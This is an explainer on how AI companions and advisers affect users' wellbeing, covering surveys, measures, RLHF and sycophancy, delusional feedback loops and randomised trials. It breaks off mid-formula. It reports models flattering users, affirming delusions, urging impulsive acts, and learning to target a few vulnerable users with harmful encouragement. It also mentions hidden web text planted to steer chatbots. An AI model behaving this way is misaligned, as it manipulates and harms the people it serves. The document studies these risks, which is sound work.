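# Emotional and wellbeing harms from AI advisers and companions, and whether others can exploit them

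## AI advisers and companions: who uses them and how wellbeing is measured

An AI adviser is a chatbot that someone asks for advice on a personal matter, such as a health worry, a job or a relationship. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the company sells it for that purpose. The terms describe uses, so the same program can be both. Researchers study how these uses affect wellbeing, meaning how well people's lives go emotionally and socially. A newer question is whether someone else could use such a chatbot to harm the user.

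People confided in computer programs as early as the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA. The program rephrased users' typed statements as questions, and some users felt that it understood them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe this "ELIZA effect" as crediting a program with more insight or sympathy than the way it works warrants. They argue that fluent chatbots strengthen the effect, and that users may experience it even when they know they are talking to a computer.

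### Kinds of system

Much of this use takes place on general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which companies sell for search, writing and work. Companion apps such as Replika give the user a persistent character to befriend or date. On Character.AI, users write their own characters or talk to ones written by others, including imitations of celebrities and anime figures. Michael Robb, who has surveyed teenagers for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for children, calls it the most popular companion platform among teens. Character.AI stopped offering minors open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides.

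Wysa, a purpose-built mental health app, leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought. Many apps of this type have relied on replies that clinicians wrote in advance. Few young people seem to use them. The Jed Foundation, a US charity that works to prevent youth suicide, and the company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools made for other purposes. A favourable trial of a clinical app is therefore evidence about only a small part of how young people use AI for their mental health.

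A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, using all the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next fragment. Its developers shape these probabilities by training it on large amounts of writing and then on people's ratings of its answers. The model usually "remembers" a user because the operator's software stores earlier chats, or notes about them, and adds them to the text the model processes in the next conversation.

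Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave some participants a model with access to their chat history and others a model without it. They also varied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model acts as if it wants a bond, for instance by claiming feelings or sharing things about itself. Even without access to chat history, the relationship-seeking versions seemed about 13 points more personalised to participants on a 100-point scale.

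### How many people use them

Before the trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked their 2,028 participants, a census-matched sample of UK adults, about past use. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for most of this use (68%), and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Those last two figures are presumably percentages of the people who had used AI in this way, since only 33% of the whole sample had. Use was more common among young people and much more common among people who used AI heavily for other things. Everyone in the sample had agreed to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month, so people who avoid AI may be missing from it.

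American adults report less use, though they were asked a narrower question. In February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said so, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

The newest figures for US teenagers come from a national survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenagers who used it enjoyed it "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey.

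Free-time use includes much more than companionship. US estimates of emotional use range from 12% to nearly three quarters. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study of 1,458 teenagers, gives the lowest figure, and Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives the highest. Other estimates appear in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

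| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| HealthDay, June 2026 | Ages 12–21 | Help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
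| The Jed Foundation, October 2026 | Middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
| Common Sense Media, July 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Ever using an "AI companion" | Nearly 3 in 4 |

Survey wording explains much of the spread. The definition of an AI companion Robb presents includes chatting about one's day and talking through feelings. Anyone can do that with ChatGPT, so a teenager who had tried it once could reasonably answer yes. "Stressed" can also be read broadly. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old who kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be fine.

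The samples also differ. The 5,500 students in The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity, so they are not nationally representative. Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of AI users, equal to about 32% of all children in the survey. The national surveys that asked directly about feelings or support thus put the share between an eighth and a third. It is probably rising, since HealthDay reports 19.2%, compared with 13.1% in a survey a year earlier. HealthDay adds that 63% of these young people had told no one.

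The most recent large survey outside the United States is Gallup's, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Companionship gets more public attention than advice, although it is the less common use.

### Questionnaires for wellbeing

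Studies of chatbots mostly measure wellbeing with short questionnaires that psychologists developed for other purposes. The World Health Organization's WHO-5, for example, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100.

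The UCLA Loneliness Scale, which exists in several lengths, has items such as "I lack companionship", answered from "never" to "often". The usual instruments for depression and anxiety are the PHQ (Patient Health Questionnaire) and the GAD (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale). Both ask how often in the past two weeks the person has been bothered by problems such as "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" (PHQ) or "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" (GAD). A four-question version combines two questions from each. A high score suggests that someone should see a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis.

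Loneliness scores measure how much people feel they lack company, so a chatbot could lower a user's score without adding anyone to their life. Kirk and colleagues therefore also used the Lubben scale, which counts the relatives and friends whom someone hears from, can confide in or could call on for help. This scale is more likely than a loneliness score to detect displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

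None of these instruments measures emotional dependence, which means needing the chatbot in order to feel all right. Its signs are distress when the chatbot is absent and difficulty cutting down. Researchers have therefore improvised their own measures. Common Sense Media asked children how hard a month without AI would be, and 20% of those who used AI chose "very" or "somewhat" hard, but this question doesn't distinguish children who rely on AI for homework from those who rely on it for comfort. Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. At the close of the study, they also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye, which recorded behaviour as well as self-reports.

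### Reading a trial result

In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or that heavy use may be displacing healthier ways of coping. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. For example, Gault reports that in the Gallup data, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friendships of any kind. Those young people might also talk to chatbots. Researchers can adjust for a factor like this statistically only if they measured it.

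A randomised trial avoids the difficulty by assigning participants to conditions by chance instead of letting them choose. The groups therefore start out alike on average in loneliness, age, family life and even traits nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

That conclusion covers only the comparison that the researchers randomised. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They can therefore say how the effects of a warmer chatbot differ from those of a colder one, but they had no group without a chatbot. The closest substitute was a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI once. The researchers call that comparison non-causal because people were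 not randomly assigned between the two studies.

Trials also miss rare events. If a month of use caused a crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would have less than a one-in-five chance of including even one case.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. Using this unit makes results from a 100-point scale and a 12-point scale comparable. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, and people would not notice it in a friend. If WHO-5 scores in some population have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 is 2 points out of 100, which is the average change if half the participants raise one of their five answers by one step. With the usual bell-shaped spread of scores, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. If one person were picked at random from each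 group, the one from the better-off group would have the higher score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

A small average drop in wellbeing can still matter across a large population. If 16% of people score below a cutoff for poor wellbeing and everyone's score falls by 0.1 standard deviations, the share below the cutoff rises to about 18.5%, or about 25 more people per thousand. The same average drop could also occur if one person in ten were worse off by a full standard deviation and the rest were unaffected.

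A finding of "no effect" also needs careful interpretation. The 95% confidence interval around an estimate gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health at zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which makes an average effect as large as 0.1 over four weeks unlikely. A trial with 50 people could also estimate zero, but with an interval from roughly −0.55 to 0.55, it could not rule out effects several times larger than 0.1 in either direction.

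### Accident, operator and third party

A chatbot can leave someone worse off by accident, without anyone intending the harm or gaining from it. For example, a model that developers train on people's ratings might learn to agree with users whether or not they are right (sycophancy), and a user might then quit a good job because the chatbot praised the idea.

Commercial harm is harm to users from design choices that serve an operator's goals, such as growth or revenue. The most commonly suspected cause is engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how much and how often people use it. An operator can cause this harm without intending to, by keeping a feature because it increases use and giving too little weight to users' wellbeing.

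A third party is anyone other than the user and the operator, such as a fraudster, a hacker, an advertiser, an abusive partner or a state. Adversarial exploitation means deliberately using a chatbot, or a person's bond with it, against that person's interests.

Suppose an AI companion urges a lonely man to stay and talk when he had planned to visit his sister. The behaviour might be a by-product of training, the operator might have rewarded longer sessions, or an outsider might have planted an instruction. Neither the man nor a researcher could tell which from the chat log alone. They would need training records, the company's internal documents or traces of tampering.

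Advertising is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a gambling firm pays the operator of a companion app to have its characters mention the firm's games. The firm is a third party and intends to change what users do, but it bought access from the operator rather than hacking the app, so the influence is both commercial and third-party. It helps to know whether the operator authorised the influence and whether anyone is knowingly working against the user. A labelled advertisement for running shoes is ordinary commerce. If the characters bring up gambling without labelling it as advertising, at moments when users have said they feel alone, the firm is exploiting users' bond with the characters, and an operator that knows of it is taking part.

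If the firm instead pays nobody and hides text on web pages in the hope that chatbots will read it and recommend the games, the user may see the same words. But the operator is now a victim too and has good reason to block the firm, whereas in the paid arrangement it has a financial reason to let the firm in. Security measures against intruders don't prevent influence that the operator has agreed to sell.

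## Theories of how talking to a chatbot could harm or help

Most theories of how chatbots could harm people start from how companies train chatbots and how people judge what they hear. Several of the features said to cause harm could also help people. Each theory is a chain of steps, so evidence against any step weakens the theory.

### Training on approval

Companies often train a chatbot on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer and score them accordingly. It then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user even when the user is wrong, agreement gets a higher score and becomes more common.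 Raters judge each reply immediately, so their choices don't measure whether the advice helped anyone a month later.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF should make a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model endorses a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time before training, and endorsements score one point higher than corrections, training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7, which raises the rate to 54%. With β at 2, the rate reaches 76%. If corrections score higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

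Reward models sometimes give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake and sometimes to replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score both kinds of reply to factual questions, after a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts, and correcting replies did so for most of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from a batch increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

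Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' bias towards agreeing with users comes from human raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a reply, and no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

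Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The collections differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, a category that matters for AI advisers. The margin for these claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing chatbots, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Whether raters reward flattery depends on whom a company asks and how.

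Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person may share the mistake. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so we can't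 tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

Sycophancy has causes other than human ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model using scoring rules that an AI judge had written to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. That model was about 3 points more likely to agree inappropriately than one trained on rules that played those values down. If models never trained on human ratings were just as sycophantic as other models, training on approval could not be the main cause.

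### The commercial push

Engagement optimisation could also lead to harm when an operator's income depends on use. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include this among their untested hypotheses and note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Use is an unreliable sign of benefit, partly because people can come to want something more without liking it more. The operator's incentive to increase use should vary with its business model. An operator that charges a flat subscription pays the computing cost of every extra message, while one that sells advertising or charges by the message earns more from longer conversations.

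Training directly on users' reactions could combine the two chains. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users described temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to give such replies. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such replies. It does show that a model can get good average ratings while seriously harming a few people.

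This theory would lose support if the features that lengthen conversations also left users better off months later, or if operators routinely dropped features that increased use but lowered wellbeing.

### The feedback loop between user and chatbot

A single sycophantic reply may do little damage. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger comes from repetition. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot affirms it. Like most people, the user gives extra weight to evidence for what he already believes. He takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The model then generates its next reply from text that includes this firmer statement.

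Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how quickly this could work. Imagine that a man gives a 1% probability to the idea that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. His odds are 1 to 99. He asks a chatbot, which agrees, and he treats its agreement as three times likelier if the plot is real than if it isn't. The rule tells him to multiply his odds by three. After five agreements they are

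1/99 × 3⁵ = 243/99 ≈ 2.45,

which is a probability of about 71%. On the way there his belief goes from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%, so most of the change comes late.

His arithmetic is correct, but the factor of three is wrong. It should be the chance that the chatbot agrees if the plot is real, divided by the chance that it agrees if there is no plot. For a chatbot that always agrees, both chances are 100% and the factor is one, so he should still give the idea a 1% chance however many times it agrees. Even with a more candid chatbot, he would be wrong to count five agreements in one conversation as five separate opinions, because each reply builds on the ones before.

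### What formal models add

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a loop. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states one of the two, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It reports one at random when replying impartially, but when replying sycophantically it picks or invents whatever best supports what she just said. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that every reply is impartial.

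The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user puts forward, the average belief across many users stays where it began, while individual users grow more certain. This fits the result from Chandra and colleagues, whose users began at 50%, with half ending up certain of each claim. If 100 people gave a delusion 1% probability and voiced it only 1% of the time, the proof implies that about one of them would end up convinced and the rest would become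 surer that it was false. The man in the worked example does much worse because he raises his suspicion every time. The loop therefore depends heavily on what people choose to talk about, and a worried person may raise a fear far more often than the probability he gives it.

Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, a chatbot showed them further sequences. Only 5.9% of those who used an unmodified GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and fell by 57 in the second. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, and a number puzzle is very different from a fear about one's colleagues. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can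 mislead people with valid examples by showing only those that fit their guess.

Chandra and colleagues found the same in simulation. When the chatbot could report only true evidence but could choose which evidence to report, the user became convinced of the falsehood less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Preventing a chatbot from making things up would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

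When the user fully knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, she estimated its sycophancy while judging the claim. This protected her well, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still became certain of a false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot chose among true statements.

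However, her remaining risk is small. If she starts out 50% sure of a claim and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, a standard result in probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Real users may have less protection, because noticing sycophancy doesn't always make people distrust it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the online discussions it covers and a loss of trust in about 1% of them.

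In other models, more of the variables can change. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which sycophancy grows as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. The paper adds the influence of other people to this model. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), sycophancy above a threshold creates two stable states of belief, one of them delusional. If that is right, a small increase in sycophancy could sometimes cause a sudden jump in fixed false beliefs.

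### Testing the loop against conversations

Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had written instructions for both characters, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

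The main rival theory is that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway, much as radio and television have supplied the content of delusions without causing them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared the two theories using 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which influence ran only from user to chatbot.

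The strongest influence, though, was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average it was equivalent to tripling the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.5. Flattery may therefore be only part of the problem, since a model also tends to continue a story it has already begun. These were severe cases, many from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The order of messages can't rule out that a worsening illness drove both sides of the conversation.

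An experiment could settle more by randomly assigning people with a mild, harmless misconception to a chatbot that agrees or one that disagrees. If both groups ended up equally confident in the misconception, the result would count against the central step of the loop, in which the chatbot's agreement makes people more confident.

### Displacement or practice

A chatbot could also harm people by taking up their time. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a chain in which a lonely or anxious person finds that a chatbot offers validation without the friction of human relationships. The person uses it more, often late at night, and loses sleep. They also have less contact with other people, so there is less chance that someone will question a strange idea. Human relationships may also start to seem disappointing by comparison. Dohnány and colleagues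 add that a chatbot spares socially anxious people the risk of rejection, which is comfortable in the short term but could slow their recovery.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes another route. People are motivated both to seek comfort and to look after those who seem distressed. A companion that acts hurt when the user says goodbye could trigger this second motive, and the user might then give the chatbot some of the care that would have gone to friends or family. To test this idea, De Freitas suggests checking whether guilt about leaving the chatbot, or a feeling of responsibility for it, predicts withdrawal from people even after controlling for how much comfort the user seeks from it.

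The opposite theory is that chatbots prepare people for human contact by letting them rehearse difficult conversations or feel accepted, which gives them the confidence to approach other people. De Freitas calls this using the companion as a "secure base", a term from research on how children explore more freely when they trust a parent to be there. He considers it the least well supported of the ways companions resemble human attachments.

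If the displacement theory is right, contact with people should fall after chatbot use rises and recover when use stops. If the practice theory is right, contact should rise, especially among shy people, who may need the chatbot less as their confidence grows. Time with a chatbot could also replace time watching television, and then neither theory would apply. Finding that heavy users have few friends would not prove displacement, since the loneliness may have come first. Each theory could be true of different people, and an average would then hide both effects.

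### Routes to benefit

The best-developed theory of how chatbots help is that they respond to the particulars of what people say, which makes people feel heard and therefore less lonely. De Freitas attributes short-term relief from loneliness to this feeling, citing experiments that include his own. If writing in a diary or talking to a purely task-focused assistant relieved loneliness as much, feeling heard would not be the explanation.

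People may disclose debts, drinking or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot without shame because they don't expect it to think less of them. Putting the problem into words could make it clearer, and a good reply could point them to a doctor or help them plan what to say to a partner. But if they felt that telling the chatbot had dealt with the matter and then told nobody else, the chatbot would have displaced help from other people.

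A chatbot's constant availability matters most when the alternative is no help, as for someone who panics at three in the morning or has months left to wait for therapy. A calming conversation could get that person through the night. But they could also stay up talking to the chatbot and lose sleep, so a study would need to measure both mood and sleep.

Whether a companion helps or harms someone also depends on what it is compared with. Knox and colleagues say that a companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that relieves a widower's loneliness but discourages him from joining a club could leave him better off than having no companion, but worse off than having one that didn't discourage him.

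### Why theory cannot settle the size or frequency of the effects

The formal models show what could happen under certain assumptions, and their results depend heavily on the numbers put into them. If the man in the worked example treated each agreement as 1.5 times as likely if the plot were real, rather than three times as likely, five agreements would raise his belief in the plot to 7% instead of 71%. Chandra and colleagues chose their own settings arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible.

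Predicting how often harm occurs would require further facts, such as how many people repeatedly bring a false belief to a chatbot, how often it agrees, and whether they also talk to a friend who doesn't. These facts can change with each new version of a model. The mechanisms can also have opposite effects on the same person, who might feel less lonely each evening but see less of his friends each month. The theories don't determine which effect is larger. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say it is unclear how common the loop is among people with mental health problems or in the general population.

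## Randomised trials of companionship and emotional conversation

Several research groups have tested these theories by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot, for anything from 15 minutes to six weeks. In the largest trial, people who talked to chatbots for a month became lonelier than people who carried on as usual. In other trials, chatbots relieved loneliness or made no detectable difference. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers compared the chatbot with different things, including another chatbot, a word game, a human stranger or nothing at all.

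### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation. People typed to the ordinary ChatGPT, spoke to a version with a professional manner, or spoke to one instructed to be expressive and emotionally engaging. They could talk about anything, or were given either a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

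The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. In the current version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

An early version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), did report that people who spoke to the chatbot finished slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, though the advantage faded among heavy users. These results came from statistical models that adjusted for how long people talked each day, but the type of chatbot affected how long they talked. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing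 someone who typed for six minutes with someone who spoke for six minutes means comparing an unusually heavy user of text with an average user of voice, and those two people may have differed before the trial began. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can undo the benefit of assigning people at random.

The early version also reported that average loneliness fell slightly over the month. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could have caused the fall, as the researchers pointed out.

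The trial doesn't show that heavier use caused worse outcomes either, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and not how long people used it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to the chatbot for longer and also finish the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them afterwards. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the analysis of real ChatGPT use that the two organisations published alongside the trial, and that analysis has the same problem.

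The random assignment weakly tests whether time itself does harm. People assigned to the expressive voice spent about 40% more time per day than those assigned to text, but did not do detectably worse. However, the increase was less than two minutes a day, and some benefit of the voice could have cancelled out harm from the extra time. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. A more direct test would assign people different amounts of time, for example by limiting some to five minutes a day and asking others to talk for an hour.

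### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, varied the chatbot's manner more finely. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained an additional list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples. Each example paired a relationship-seeking reply with a more distant one. Adding the vector to the activations at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, made relationship-seeking replies more probable. Subtracting it made them less probable. If h stands for the original activations and v for the steering vector, the steered model continues its calculation from

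h + λv,

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. It works like a dial. They used five settings: −1 (the coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (the most relationship-seeking).

Telling the model in words to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked for a change of style partway through a conversation, for example by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool. Models with only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent as before.

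Turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at a λ of 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some of the warmer versions' effects might therefore come from agreeing with people more rather than from acting like a friend.

Kirk and colleagues used the same scale to measure how companies' models have changed. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model with λ at 0.28, which is above the trial's midpoint. The trend isn't weighted by how many people used each model, and it relies on an AI's judgement of single replies.

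In the main trial, 2,028 participants talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. They were assigned to discuss either emotional matters or UK policy, and chose from 25 topics within that area. After each conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100.

Ratings of likeability and engagement peaked at moderate values of λ, where the model was moderately relationship-seeking, and fell at the warmest setting. Measures of attachment, such as sadness when the conversations ended, followed a similar curve. This matters for the theory of engagement optimisation because a company that tuned a model purely for appeal would tend to settle near the level of warmth that also produces the most attachment, even without intending to.

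### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the ratings people gave after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations with the AI were over.

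In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones.

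Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat more steeply for the warmer ones. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. People who had used the relationship-seeking models were also about 6 points more inclined by the end to seek companionship from AI in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

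The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's relationship-seeking did. Reliance meant acting on what the AI said or wishing to consult it between sessions. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with policy debates, and the gap widened over the month. Relationship-seeking raised it by 2.7 points. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats, which many companion apps advertise, made no detectable difference to how much people liked the model.

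It is less clear that the rise in sadness amounts to wanting in the addiction researchers' sense. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and people may feel sad when any pleasant daily routine ends, even if they don't crave it. How participants said goodbye partly supports the idea that they wanted the AI in this sense. At the end of the study, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to it, compared with 28% of people in the separate study who had talked to it only once. But people were about as likely to say goodbye to relationship-avoiding models as to relationship-seeking ones. Many said goodbye to the coldest version, and the researchers suggest they may have been curious how it would respond.

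Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's own trend. They called it a sign of dependency if someone's liking fell over the month while their sadness at endings rose, and a little under a quarter of participants fitted this description. To compare the versions, the researchers used the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It gives the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

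number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure).

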